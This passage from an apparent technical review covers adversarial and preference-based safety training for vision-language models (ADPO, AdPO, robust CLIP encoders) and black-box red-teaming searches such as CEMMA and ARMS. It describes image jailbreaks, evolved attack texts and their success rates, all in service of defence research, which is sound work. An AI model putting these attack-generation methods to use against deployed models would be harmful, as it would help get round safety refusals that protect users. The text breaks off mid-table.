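With AdvXLCLIP-L as the encoder, the same training raised the caption score under attack from 41.6 to 43.5 and question-answering accuracy from 25.9% to 30.2%. On clean images, the caption score fell from 96.1 to 92.1 and accuracy from 51.9% to 49.4%. Accuracy therefore rose more under attack than it fell on clean images, but the caption score did not, and its 1.9-point gain could be chance with 500 images per dataset. The robust encoder had already raised the caption score by 28.6 points over FARE, so it contributes far more than the training.

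The additional training slightly improved results on POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that are not in the picture. It raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 83.4 to 84.8. Ordinary CLIP scored 86.4 and FARE scored 77.1.

Malik and colleagues got the best results when adversarial training did not update the encoder. Updating it lowered the caption score under attack from 43.5 to 35.1, apparently because the comparatively short instruction tuning damaged the robustness gained in the long adversarial pretraining. Using more PGD steps in training did not help much. The score was 42.1 with one step, 43.5 with three and 42.7 with five. Adding adversarial training to LLaVA's first stage made captioning slightly worse and question answering slightly better, and took considerably more computation.

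E2AT reports success when training the same parts of LLaVA on altered images, whereas the training with CLIP failed. The results probably differ because the model has to learn a different kind of answer in each case. If an attack has scrambled the visual tokens, the language model can no longer tell what the photograph shows, and training it cannot restore that information. It can still recognise a harmful request in the text and refuse. Refusal training can therefore work with a fragile encoder, but describing an attacked image correctly requires an encoder that preserves the image's content.

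Measurements inside the model support this account. Malik and colleagues compared the visual tokens of clean and attacked images using cosine similarity, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. The similarity was 0.53 with ordinary CLIP and about 0.95 with the robust encoder and adversarial training. Adding random noise to the attacked image raised CLIP's similarity to 0.71, because the attack depends on a precise pattern that noise disrupts.

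Adding noise without retraining brought the ordinary model's scores under attack close to those of the robust models, even when the attacker optimised the image over many noisy copies. Malik and colleagues don't claim that this defence holds against an attacker who knows all of it and adapts fully to it, so it doesn't replace adversarial training in the white-box setting.

Their robust models also produced much less toxic text under white-box image jailbreaks, even though the training did not involve harmful requests. This is probably because a robust encoder limits how much an altered image can weaken the language model's existing refusals. The encoder adds no new refusals, so if the model would answer a harmful request accompanied by an ordinary photograph, the language model itself still has to be trained to refuse it.

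## What does adversarial preference optimisation add?

SafeMLLM's contrastive terms train the model to make a refusal more likely than a compliant answer to the same request. Preference optimisation is a family of training methods based entirely on such comparisons between answers. Two research groups have combined it with a search for worst-case images, in methods named ADPO and AdPO. ADPO trains a model to refuse harmful requests while an attacker alters the image. AdPO trains a model to describe a distorted image correctly, and its training includes no harmful requests. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists both as preference-based defences, but they solve different problems and their scores can't be compared.

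### Direct preference optimisation

People usually find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one, so developers collect these judgements to train language models. In the older method, they fit a separate reward model to predict the judgements, then use reinforcement learning to raise the language model's reward, with a penalty for drifting from its starting point. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) showed how to train on the same judgements with a single loss and no separate reward model.

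Their derivation starts from the best possible solution to the penalised problem. If r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to input x, the best model is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Here π_ref is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model before this training, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z(x). A standard model of human choice puts the probability that someone prefers one answer to another at σ of the difference between their rewards. Both answers respond to the same x, so Z(x) cancels. With y⁺ for the preferred answer, y⁻ for the rejected one and π_θ for the model in training, the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO) is

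$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\Big)$$

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that this loss limits drift through the reference model. A smaller β loosens the limit, allowing the model to move much further from the reference. For example, if the preferred answer has one more unit of reward than the rejected one, the best model multiplies the reference model's odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one by about 2.7 when β = 1, and by about 22,000 when β = 0.1.

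In an example with β = 0.1, the preferred answer to a harmful request is a refusal. After some training, the log-ratio for the refusal is +2, so the model gives it about 7.4 times the probability that the reference does. The log-ratio for the harmful answer is −3, so the model gives it about a twentieth of the reference's probability. The loss is −log σ(0.1 × (2 + 3)) = −log σ(0.5), or about 0.47. Before training, when the two models were identical, the loss was 0.69.

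Now an attacker alters the image, and the log-ratios shift to −1 for the refusal and +4 for the harmful answer. The loss rises to −log σ(−0.5), about 0.97, which is higher than before training. Ordinary DPO computes the loss only on the clean image, so the loss recorded during training is 0.47 and doesn't reflect the weakness.

Training on the attacked image would also produce a stronger correction. The update weights each pair by β times σ(−x), where x is the number inside the loss, so pairs in the wrong order count for more. This σ value is 0.38 for the clean image and 0.62 for the attacked one. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the language model to degenerate.

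However, the loss shares a weakness with SafeMLLM's contrastive terms. Log-ratios of −20 and −25 also give a loss of 0.47, even though the model has become far less likely to produce either answer.

### Two places to put the attack

Weng, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Adversary-Aware DPO*, brought adversarial training into DPO at two points, the reference model and the loss. Their inner search is the same at both. For each harmful request and its image, PGD looks for a small pixel change δ* that makes the rejected answer as probable as possible:

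$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x_I+\delta,\,x_T)$$

where x_I is the image and x_T the text. This isn't quite the worst case for the DPO loss, which also rises when the refusal becomes less probable. The two usually go together, since a harmful answer and a refusal compete for the same probability, but the search doesn't aim at the refusal directly.

AR-DPO changes only the reference model. Before any preference training, Weng and colleagues train a model to give the safe answer on attacked images and the normal answer on ordinary questions. They minimise −log π(y⁺ | x_I + δ*, x_T) plus α times the usual loss on ordinary data. They then use this model as the reference for DPO on clean images. If the model in training starts as a copy of its reference, as is usual in DPO, it inherits the reference's resistance to attack.

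AT-DPO keeps an ordinary reference model and changes the loss. At each step, the search attacks the current model, and the loss uses the attacked image for the model in training and the clean image for the reference. ADPO makes both changes:

$$L_{\text{ADPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x_I+\delta^*,x_T)}{\pi_{\text{AT}}(y^+\mid x_I,x_T)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x_I+\delta^*,x_T)}{\pi_{\text{AT}}(y^-\mid x_I,x_T)}\Big)$$

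where π_AT is the adversarially trained reference.

| Method | Reference model | Image given to the model in training |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Ordinary | Clean |
| AR-DPO | Adversarially trained | Clean |
| AT-DPO | Ordinary | Attacked |
| ADPO | Adversarially trained | Attacked |

Computing the reference terms on the clean image sets a higher target for the model under attack. Call a model's margin the log-probability of the refusal minus that of the harmful answer. The loss is then −log σ(β(m − m_ref)), where m is the margin of the model in training on the attacked image and m_ref is the reference's margin. Suppose β is 0.1, an ordinary reference has a margin of +10 on the clean image and −10 on the attacked one, and the model in training has reached −5 under attack, so it still prefers the harmful answer. If the reference terms also used the attacked image, the difference in margins would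 be +5 and the loss only 0.47. With the clean image, the difference is −15 and the loss is 1.70, so training still pushes the model strongly towards refusing. The loss falls below 0.69 only when the model under attack prefers the refusal more strongly than the reference does on the clean image.

Xhonneux and colleagues had used the same arrangement for text-only models in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024), applying the attack to the embeddings. They left out harmless training data, arguing that the comparison with the original model already keeps the new one from refusing everything. Weng and colleagues use harmless data only while training the reference model, not in the ADPO loss.

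The training data consist of only 200 harmful image-text pairs and 500 ordinary examples from LLaVA's own training set. The harmful pairs include 80 multimodal requests from HarmBench (a standard collection of harmful requests), 40 of its text requests paired with blank images, and 80 made by printing requests in images or generating pictures of them. In most experiments, the preferred answer is always the same short apology and refusal. A variant, ADPO-CoT, replaces it with GPT-4o's explanations of why the request is unsafe.

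### How far ADPO lowered attack success

In February 2025, Weng and colleagues released their first results, for LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B. They added three newer models in the version published that November. Two of their five tests are white-box image attacks on 200 requests. MMPGDBlank optimises a separate image for each request, and VisualAdv optimises one image for all of them. The other three tests are black-box and use jailbreak texts printed in images, a sample of FigStep and MM-SafetyBench prompts, and typed jailbreak texts accompanied by related pictures. An automatic classifier judged the answers.

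The table gives the ASR in per cent, for LLaVA-1.5 before the slash and LLaVA-1.6 after it.

| Training | Image per request | One image for all | Printed jailbreaks | FigStep and MM-SafetyBench | Typed jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0 / 48.5 | 64.5 / 33.5 | 22.2 / 8.5 | 55.1 / 58.3 | 42.0 / 56.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 76.0 / 22.5 | 19.0 / 6.5 | 0.5 / 2.0 | 10.3 / 25.4 | 27.1 / 34.2 |
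| DPO | 33.0 / 7.0 | 12.0 / 2.0 | 0.7 / 1.2 | 8.8 / 7.1 | 9.6 / 27.1 |
| AR-DPO | 1.0 / 8.5 | 2.5 / 0 | 0 / 0.2 | 0 / 0 | 2.4 / 2.4 |
| AT-DPO | 8.5 / 3.5 | 7.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 3.4 / 4.9 | 9.1 / 21.3 |
| ADPO | 0.5 / 0 | 5.0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0.2 | 0.2 / 8.4 |

On LLaVA-1.5, supervised fine-tuning nearly eliminated the printed jailbreaks but barely affected the attack that searches for a new image each time, which still succeeded 76% of the time. Yin and colleagues found the same pattern with VLGuard. Ordinary DPO on the same kind of data reduced the search attack's success rate to 33%, and ADPO reduced it to 0.5%.

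With 200 requests, 0.5% is one success, and AR-DPO's 1.0% is two. The paper gives ADPO's result on LLaVA-1.6 as 0 in one place and 0.5% in another. AR-DPO did better than ADPO against the shared image on LLaVA-1.5 and against typed jailbreaks on LLaVA-1.6.

The zeros in the middle columns deserve less weight than those for the white-box attacks, because the training set includes printed requests and generated pictures, the formats FigStep and MM-SafetyBench use. The same caution applies to the comparison with hosted models on the three black-box tests, where a model that refused everything would have scored zero. LLaVA-1.5 with ADPO averaged 0.07% on these tests, GPT-4o 8.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.5%.

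AT-DPO is weak against text jailbreaks. On LLaVA-1.6 they succeeded 21.3% of the time, compared with 27.1% for ordinary DPO, and on LLaVA-1.5 the two methods were practically equal. Weng and colleagues explain that AT-DPO alters only images during training, so it may not generalise to attacks in the text. This fits the small difference from ordinary DPO, but it doesn't explain why AR-DPO cut the success rate to 2.4% on both models, because its reference model was also trained on altered images and unaltered text.

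Weng and colleagues say the adversarially trained reference is better at recognising harmful meaning wherever it appears. A simpler possibility is that two stages of refusal training make AR-DPO and ADPO more likely to refuse in general. On the LLaVA models, their scores fell more than AT-DPO's on most of the tests of ordinary questions, as would be expected if they had become more cautious overall.

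### Pixels or internal layers

Changing an image's pixels can only indirectly affect how the model processes the typed request, so Weng and colleagues also searched for perturbations inside the language model. They added these to the activations at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, where information from the image and the text has already mixed. In principle, this covers attacks through either the image or the text.

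In practice it did worse. The figures are the ASR of the per-request image attack, in per cent.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5, pixels | LLaVA-1.5, layers | LLaVA-1.6, pixels | LLaVA-1.6, layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR-DPO | 1.0 | 2.5 | 8.5 | 11.0 |
| AT-DPO | 8.5 | 31.5 | 3.5 | 12.0 |
| ADPO | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 10.5 |

Ordinary DPO, which uses no search, scored 33.0% on LLaVA-1.5 and 7.0% on LLaVA-1.6 against this attack. The layer search therefore added almost nothing to AT-DPO on LLaVA-1.5, and all three layer versions did worse than ordinary DPO on LLaVA-1.6. The layer versions also lacked the expected advantage on text. Typed jailbreaks succeeded against the layer version of AT-DPO 14.9% of the time on LLaVA-1.5 and 29.1% on LLaVA-1.6, compared with 9.1% and 21.3% for the pixel version. On the FigStep and MM-SafetyBench sample, the layer version on LLaVA-1.5 had an ASR of 23.1%, compared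 with 8.8% for ordinary DPO.

To explain this result, Weng and colleagues suggest in their first release that the model overfits to patterns that occur only in its internal layers. In the published version, they add that pixel changes are closer to real attacks and that the layer search may be a harder optimisation problem. None of these explanations has been tested directly. The result also depends on how large a change the search may make inside the layers, and there is no natural way to match that limit to a limit of 8 brightness steps in a pixel.

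SafeMLLM's success with an embedding search is consistent with this, because that search operates only on the language model's input. Weng and colleagues perturb activations much deeper in the network, and many of those perturbed states may not correspond to any image or text.

### AdPO: describing a distorted image correctly

Like TeCoA and FARE, AdPO retrains only the image encoder. In *AdPO*, Liu, Gui and colleagues (2026) argue that the earlier methods work on embeddings alone and produce encoders that lose fine detail. In one of their examples, a model using FARE's encoder described an unaltered photograph of a tray with a sandwich and French fries as "a table of food". AdPO therefore judges the encoder by what a language model writes from its output.

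A training step goes as follows:

1. Take a photograph from ImageNet, without its label.
2. Run FARE's search on it, with ten steps of PGD and a limit of 2/255, to get an altered version.
3. Ask the model to describe both versions, with one of 18 prompts such as "What does the image show?" The description of the clean photograph becomes the preferred answer y⁺, and the description of the altered one becomes the rejected answer y⁻.
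4. Compute the loss and update the image encoder.

The model writes both the preferred and the rejected answers, and it writes new ones as training proceeds, so people don't write or rank any of them. To save computation, Liu and colleagues train the encoder inside a small model whose language part has 450 million weights, then move the encoder to LLaVA-1.5-7B for testing.

The preference part of the loss pairs each description with the image that produced it:

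$$L_{\text{PIO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x_{\text{adv}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x_{\text{adv}})}\Big)$$

Here x is the clean image with its prompt, x_adv is the altered image with the same prompt, and β is 0.1. The two answers respond to different inputs, so the Z terms in the original DPO derivation no longer cancel. The loss therefore has the form of DPO but lacks its theoretical justification, and the support for using it is empirical.

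Liu and colleagues see two shortcomings in this loss. A model can reduce it by learning which kind of text to favour while ignoring the image. The loss also makes the wrong description of the altered image less likely without making the right one more likely. They therefore add a second part, which trains the model to give the clean image's description when it receives the altered image:

$$L_{\text{AIO}}=-\sum_{t}\text{sg}(q_t)\,\log q_t,\qquad q_t=\pi_\theta(y^+_t\mid y^+_{<t},\,x_{\text{adv}})$$

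Here, q_t is the probability of the correct token at position t, and sg means training treats the factor as a fixed number. The full loss is L_PIO + λL_AIO, with λ = 1.

The factor q makes training concentrate less on the words the attack has made least plausible. For an ordinary log loss, the slope with respect to a word's probability q is 1/q in size, so it is 100 for a word with probability 0.01 and 1.1 for a word with probability 0.9. Multiplying by q makes both slopes 1. Liu and colleagues say that concentrating mostly on the least plausible words, as an ordinary loss would, leads to overfitting.

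### How robust AdPO's encoder is

Liu and colleagues attacked LLaVA-1.5-7B on 500 images per dataset, running 100 steps of APGD against each of up to five correct answers. All the retrained encoders were trained with changes of up to 2/255. The table gives scores under attack at 2/255 before the slash and at 4/255 after it. COCO and Flickr30k test captioning, scored with CIDEr, and the other two datasets test question answering, scored by percentage accuracy.

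| Encoder | COCO | Flickr30k | TextVQA | VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 4.0 / 3.1 | 1.6 / 1.0 | 0.5 / 0 | 2.9 / 0 |
| TeCoA | 44.2 / 30.3 | 23.2 / 15.3 | 12.1 / 8.8 | 33.8 / 21.8 |
| FARE | 53.6 / 31.0 | 29.5 / 17.5 | 14.7 / 9.1 | 34.9 / 23.0 |
| AdPO | 68.9 / 47.6 | 38.6 / 27.9 | 24.2 / 17.6 | 52.3 / 37.6 |

AdPO leads in every column, and its scores on clean images stay close to the original encoder's. It also beat five other retrained encoders, the best of which reached 57.2 on COCO at 2/255. AdPO still outscored FARE on COCO under larger changes than either had trained on, by 42.5 to 25.2 at 8/255 and by 20.2 to 8.2 at 16/255. The gaps on COCO were 16 to 24 points for three other models, Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3.5 and BLIP-2.

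It is less clear how the encoder would perform under the stricter attack of Malik and colleagues, which removed most of FARE's apparent robustness. Even under a weaker attack, AdPO averages 33.5 over COCO and Flickr30k at 8/255, below the caption score of 41.6 that AdvXLCLIP-L kept in the stricter test. AdPO's short retraining therefore probably doesn't match adversarial pretraining, although a firm answer would require testing both encoders under the same attack.

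Liu and colleagues also tried to make the model output five specific false sentences, on 20 images each, using 10,000 attack steps at 4/255. All 100 attempts succeeded with ordinary CLIP, three with FARE and none with AdPO, though the difference between FARE and AdPO could easily be chance. The AdPO encoder did fail when the false sentence was close to the truth. An attack changed people "walking" down a street to people "playing" in the model's output, and a frisbee to a plate.

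In a small jailbreak test with 40 harmful prompts and unaltered images, 14 prompts succeeded with ordinary CLIP and 8 with AdPO. When the images were altered by up to about 16/255, 25 succeeded with CLIP, 16 with TeCoA and FARE, and still 8 with AdPO. This supports the view that a robust encoder prevents an altered image from weakening existing refusals. The drop from 14 to 8 on unaltered images is harder to explain because AdPO's training contains no refusals. With only 40 prompts, it may be chance. Liu and colleagues warn that these results may overestimate the protection.

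### How much comes from preferences and how much from the search

The published version of the ADPO paper adds a baseline of direct adversarial training without a reference model, which makes it possible to roughly separate the effect of preference optimisation from that of adversarial training. The figures are again the ASR of the per-request image attack, in per cent.

| Training | Search for attacks | DPO loss | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2-VL | InternVL2 |
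|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 84.0 | 30.0 | 65.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | No | No | 76.0 | 10.0 | 49.5 |
| DPO | No | Yes | 33.0 | 6.0 | 33.5 |
| Direct adversarial training | Yes | No | 17.5 | 9.5 | 34.5 |
| AT-DPO | Yes | Yes | 8.5 | 4.5 | 19.0 |
| ADPO | Yes, in both stages | Yes | 0.5 | 1.5 | 9.0 |

DPO and AT-DPO give the cleanest comparison because both use a β of 0.1 and ten passes over the data. Adding the search cut the ASR by about three-quarters on LLaVA-1.5 and by somewhat less than half on InternVL2. On Qwen2-VL, the difference was three requests out of 200.

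The preference loss also seems to help, with or without a search, but the evidence for it is weaker. Weng and colleagues list two passes over the data for supervised fine-tuning and for adversarial training, but ten for DPO and AT-DPO, so some of the gain may come from longer training.

Direct adversarial training is also a weak baseline. Its loss is the log-probability of the harmful answer minus that of the refusal, so it can fall without limit as the harmful answer becomes less likely. Weng and colleagues report that this made training unstable and the model's writing worse, and they credit DPO's reference model with preventing it. The log σ function in DPO would also help, and SafeMLLM uses it without a reference model. A fairer test of the reference model would compare ADPO with a loss that uses log σ but has no reference model.

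It is also unclear how much the adversarially trained reference contributes. On LLaVA-1.5, AR-DPO and ADPO used a β of 0.01, while DPO and AT-DPO used 0.1, so AR-DPO and ADPO had more freedom to move away from the reference. On LLaVA-1.6, where β was 0.1 throughout, AR-DPO's ASR under the per-request attack was 8.5%, slightly above ordinary DPO's 7.0%. The main results also omit the reference model on its own, so they don't show how much the preference stage added to it.

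The choice of preference loss appears to matter little. Weng and colleagues tried IPO, which is related to DPO but trains toward a fixed gap between the two answers instead of an ever wider one. On Qwen2.5-VL, adding the adversarial parts lowered the ASR from 9.5% to 0.5% with IPO and from 7.5% to 1.0% with DPO. The search doesn't have to be very thorough either. When they replaced PGD in AT-DPO with a one-step attack, the ASR went from 8.5% to 4.0% on LLaVA-1.5, from 3.5% to 6.0% on LLaVA-1.6, and from 19% to 26% on InternVL2.

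The ablations suggest that preferences contribute less to AdPO than its name implies. On VQAv2, accuracy under attack was 42.2% with direct adversarial training and 41.1% with a version of AdPO that kept the preference loss but used an ordinary log loss on the altered images. Restoring the factor that evens out the pressure on words raised AdPO's accuracy to 52.3%. AdPO was therefore more robust than direct adversarial training only with that factor, which is unrelated to preferences.

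The first release of the method, by Liu, Gui and colleagues (2025), supports the same conclusion. It combined the preference loss with an ordinary log loss and scored 34.1% on VQAv2 at 2/255, no better than FARE's 34.9%, though it beat FARE by nine points on COCO captions. In the same release, a preference loss without a reference model scored 30.7% under attack on VQAv2, while three versions with a reference model scored 32.0% to 32.6%. The 2025 text contradicts itself on whether a larger λ makes the model more robust. In the 2026 version, robustness rose with λ up to about 1 while clean performance hardly changed, so training on the correct description of the altered image adds robustness that the preference loss alone does not provide.

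## Can the search work without access to the model's internals?

SafeMLLM, E2AT and ADPO all search by following gradients, which a developer can always compute for its own model. The main problem is that gradient search is bad at finding ordinary sentences and legible pictures, which many working jailbreaks consist of. A search that needs only the model's answers can look for such inputs, and it also works on models whose weights are private.

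### Why gradients miss meaningful attacks

A gradient describes the effect of very small changes, but rewriting "list the ingredients" as a chatty email to a colleague changes dozens of words at once. A search that swaps one token at a time would have to pass through strings that are part command and part email. If these work worse than the original, the search discards them and never reaches the email.

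Images pose the same difficulty. Adding printed words to an image changes its pixels far more than the usual limits allow. Without those limits, the search could produce printed words, but a huge number of pixel patterns raise the loss and hardly any are legible, so the search will almost certainly end at one that looks like noise.

Gradient searches also optimize a proxy for harm, usually the probability that the model's answer begins compliantly. A judge's rating of the finished answer would be a more direct target, but it can't be differentiated with respect to the input because the model generates the answer through a series of discrete word choices.

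### A loop of attacker, target and judge

Black-box searches use the rating itself. An attacker, usually a language model, writes an input. The target answers it, and a judge, usually another language model, rates how harmful the answer is. The attacker receives the rating, and often the answer too, and writes a new input. For a harmful request t, the loop looks for

$$\max_{a\in A}\; J\big(M(a),\,t\big)$$

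where M(a) is the target's answer to input a, and J is the judge's rating of that answer. A is the set of inputs the attacker can write. It replaces Δ, the set of allowed changes in the min-max formula, but nobody can state its limits as a number. They depend on what the attacker model has learned and which tools it has.

A gradient gives the search a number for every pixel value, while one query in this loop may return only a single rating. The loop can work with so little information because the attacker's proposals are already fluent, so the search doesn't have to go through nonsense. The feedback still matters. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) found that an attacker querying a text model succeeded more often when it saw the result of each attempt before making the next than when it made the same number of independent attempts, especially when that number was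 large.

The loop depends heavily on the judge. An attacker can get a higher rating by drifting towards a different request that the target answers more readily, and training on that attack would teach the target little about the original request. Most of these systems therefore check that the attack or the answer still concerns the original request.

### How CEMMA evolves its attacks

CEMMA, released in March 2026, applies this loop to vision-language models and retrains the target as the search goes on. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolutionary Multi-Modal Alignment via Structured Adversarial Evolution*, built it as a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidates and breeds new ones from the best. Each candidate consists of an image, a text and a label that names the intended harm. One generation goes as follows:

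1. Fill the population with attacks from published benchmarks, including FigStep and the query-relevant (QR) images of MM-SafetyBench.
2. Send each candidate to the target and record the answer.
3. Have the judge rate each answer. The judge sees the answer and the label but not the attack. It gives −1 for an irrelevant answer, 1 for a refusal, 2 for harmless general information, 3 for a borderline answer, and 4 or 5 for a harmful one. An attack succeeds if the answer is relevant and its rating reaches a set threshold.
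4. Add all successful attacks to an archive, and select those with the highest ratings as parents. If none succeeded, draw a new population from the benchmarks.
5. Have a language model write new texts from the parents, using three operators.
6. Fine-tune the target on the archive mixed with harmless dialogues. The training answer for each archived attack is a refusal, made by rewriting the harmful answer that the target gave.
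7. Use the new texts as the next population, adding benchmark attacks if there are too few, and repeat the search on the updated target.

The three operators are mutation, crossover and differential evolution. Mutation rewords a successful text without changing its meaning. Crossover applies the general structure of a successful text to a failed one, which keeps its own image and request. Differential evolution identifies how a successful text differs in style from a failed one and makes the same kind of change to a third text. It is named after a numerical method that adds a multiple of the difference between two vectors to a third. Texts can't be subtracted, so CEMMA uses a language model to describe the difference and apply it.

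Repeated rewriting can gradually change the request in a text. CEMMA therefore produces fewer mutations from older lineages, though Shi and colleagues say that this drift remains a problem in longer runs.

CEMMA's main limit is that it never changes the image. Shi and colleagues kept it fixed because evolving both the image and the text would greatly enlarge the search, and because editing an image can change what the text refers to. CEMMA can therefore find new texts to go with existing attack images, but not new ways of putting a request into an image.

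### Did evolution make the attacks stronger?

To test the search alone, Shi and colleagues attacked a fixed target, Qwen-VL-Plus, with 60 candidates over five generations. The initial benchmark attacks succeeded 38.6% of the time on SafeBench, the question set behind FigStep. The highest rate in any generation was 78.6% when GPT-5 wrote the new texts, and between 62.7% and 75.9% when four other models did. On MM-SafetyBench, the rate rose from 39.3% to between 56.9% and 78.6%.

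The rise is too large and consistent to be chance, but its size is uncertain. With 60 candidates, each rate has a standard error of five to six points, and reporting the best of several generations tends to overstate the rise. Selection can also raise the success rate without making any single attack stronger. A mutated text keeps its parent's image and request, so the population fills up with requests that the target was already likely to answer.

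The results by attack type suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. MML-WR, the strongest type in the starting population, succeeded often from the beginning and stayed at about the same level. FigStep and QR started much lower and improved substantially, but only when the search used crossover or differential evolution. Mutation alone soon stopped helping. When Shi and colleagues evolved each type separately, the weak ones hardly improved, so most of the gain seems to come from transferring the structure of strong attacks to weak ones. The search therefore also depends on its starting population, because it mainly recombines structures that were already published.

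### Did training on evolved attacks make models safer?

For the full method, Shi and colleagues used 20 candidates and three generations, so the archive could hold at most 60 attacks. They report a training mixture of 5% archived attacks and 90% harmless dialogues from VLGuard, and don't account for the remaining 5%. They compare the resulting model with one fine-tuned on the original, unevolved attacks.

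Both kinds of fine-tuning reduced the ASR to zero on FigStep and on two other types of image attack, one of which the training search did not use. The table shows the ASR, in per cent, for the tests that at least one fine-tuned model still failed. The search used the QR attacks on SafeBench questions but not the other two sets.

| Model | Training | QR, SafeBench | QR, MM-SafetyBench | VLGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
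| Qwen3-VL-8B | None | 14.3 | 10.0 | 17.9 |
| | Fixed attacks | 0 | 5.0 | 13.2 |
| | CEMMA | 0 | 0 | 5.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 88.9 | 73.3 | 66.7 |
| | Fixed attacks | 50.0 | 6.2 | 39.5 |
| | CEMMA | 10.0 | 0 | 34.2 |

CEMMA did at least as well as fixed attacks in every column, but the differences on VLGuard are so small that they could easily be chance. The percentages fit 5 successes in 38 requests against 2 in 39 for Qwen3-VL, and 15 in 38 against 13 in 38 for LLaVA. The largest gap, from 50% to 10% on LLaVA, is for a type of attack the search had used.

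The experiment shows that fine-tuning on a few dozen attacks greatly reduces the success of similar ones, but it only weakly supports the claim that evolving the attacks first reduces it further. On Qwen3-VL, CEMMA caused no refusals of VLGuard's harmless requests, although the harmless dialogues used in training also came from VLGuard. Shi and colleagues also combined CEMMA with AdaShield, a defence that adds a protective prompt.

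### When the search keeps finding the same attack

An attacker rewarded only for success has no incentive to vary its method once one pattern works. Training the target on the resulting prompts would mostly teach it to refuse that pattern.

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against a text model that didn't change. By the end, 86.3% of its attacks used a single tactic, even though the requests it started from were varied. When the target was trained at the same time, no tactic exceeded 30% of attacks, and the effective number of tactics rose from 1.9 to 4.6. But joint training without a hidden reasoning step before each attack produced the least varied attacks of all, so a changing target wasn't sufficient to keep attacks varied.

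Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI also found that attackers trained against a single model often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training against many different models reduced this problem, because an attack that beats one model may fail on another. In one run against nine fixed models, the attacks found for one model often failed on the other eight, so the attacker had evidently learned to look for weaknesses specific to each model.

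*ARMS* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a language-model agent a set of tools for building image-and-text attacks and up to 30 steps per request. It deals with collapse through its memory, a grid with one row per category of risk and one column per type of attack. Each cell holds one successful attempt, and a new attempt replaces it only if the judge rates the resulting answer as more harmful. A type of attack that works very well can therefore fill its own column but can't push out the others.

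For each new request, the agent usually retrieves the few stored attempts most similar to it. Sometimes it ignores the memory and explores instead. With the settings that Chen and colleagues chose, the probability of exploring on the i-th request is

$$\varepsilon_i = 0.1 + 0.9\,e^{-(i-1)}$$

This is 100% for the first request, 43% for the second and 12% for the fifth, and it never falls below 10%. Most free exploration therefore happens in the first few requests, and later variety has to come mainly from the grid.

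Chen and colleagues measured variety as one minus the cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of different attacks, so identical attacks score 0. ARMS averaged 0.42, and the three other methods scored between 0.21 and 0.29. They compared whole systems, so the results don't isolate the memory's contribution. Two attacks that rely on the same trick can also have different embeddings because their layouts or topics differ.

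### ARMS as a source of training data

ARMS often succeeds against deployed models, but its main product for a defender is a dataset of 30,000 attacks in 51 risk categories. The categories cover general AI risks, the EU AI Act, a standard list of web security risks, and rules for the US financial industry. The agent can start from a written definition of a risk and generate its own harmful requests. The dataset contains 27,776 single-message attacks and 2,224 conversations of 4 to 12 turns. Chen and colleagues also selected 1,020 attacks, 20 per category, as a fixed test.

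For training, they replaced each harmful answer with a refusal written by another model. The refusal includes reasoning that names the violated policy and explains why the request breaks it. They also used an existing technique for teaching a model to return to refusing after it has begun a harmful answer.

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of InternVL3-38B, one on harmless data alone, one on harmless data plus the JailbreakV attacks, and one on harmless data plus the ARMS dataset. They then attacked each version with ARMS, with X-Teaming, which holds a text conversation with the target, and with SI-Attack, which sends an image with text. The number before each slash is the average harm rating on 60 requests from the StrongReject benchmark, as a percentage of the maximum. The number after it is the percentage of 65 requests based on the EU AI Act that received the highest harm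 rating.

| Training data | ARMS | X-Teaming | SI-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.5 / 87.7 | 82.7 / 50.8 | 67.7 / 67.7 |
| Harmless only | 95.0 / 89.2 | 80.8 / 53.8 | 66.5 / 70.8 |
| Harmless and JailbreakV | 98.0 / 87.7 | 86.5 / 56.9 | 20.6 / 16.9 |
| Harmless and ARMS | 69.6 / 29.2 | 17.3 / 3.1 | 0 / 0 |

Training on JailbreakV helped only against SI-Attack, while training on the ARMS dataset helped against all three attacks. The X-Teaming result is the most persuasive because a different system wrote those attacks. The EU AI Act results are less surprising, since the training data cover risks from the same law.

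The ARMS agent still averaged 69.6% of the maximum harm rating on StrongReject against the model trained on the agent's earlier attacks. Chen and colleagues report only one round of training, so the experiment is safety fine-tuning on a search-generated dataset, not full adversarial training.

Performance on ordinary tasks changed little. The table shows percentage accuracy on two sets of exam questions with images (MMMU and the harder MMMU-Pro) and on MathVista, which tests mathematics with figures.

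| Training data | MMMU | MMMU-Pro | MathVista |
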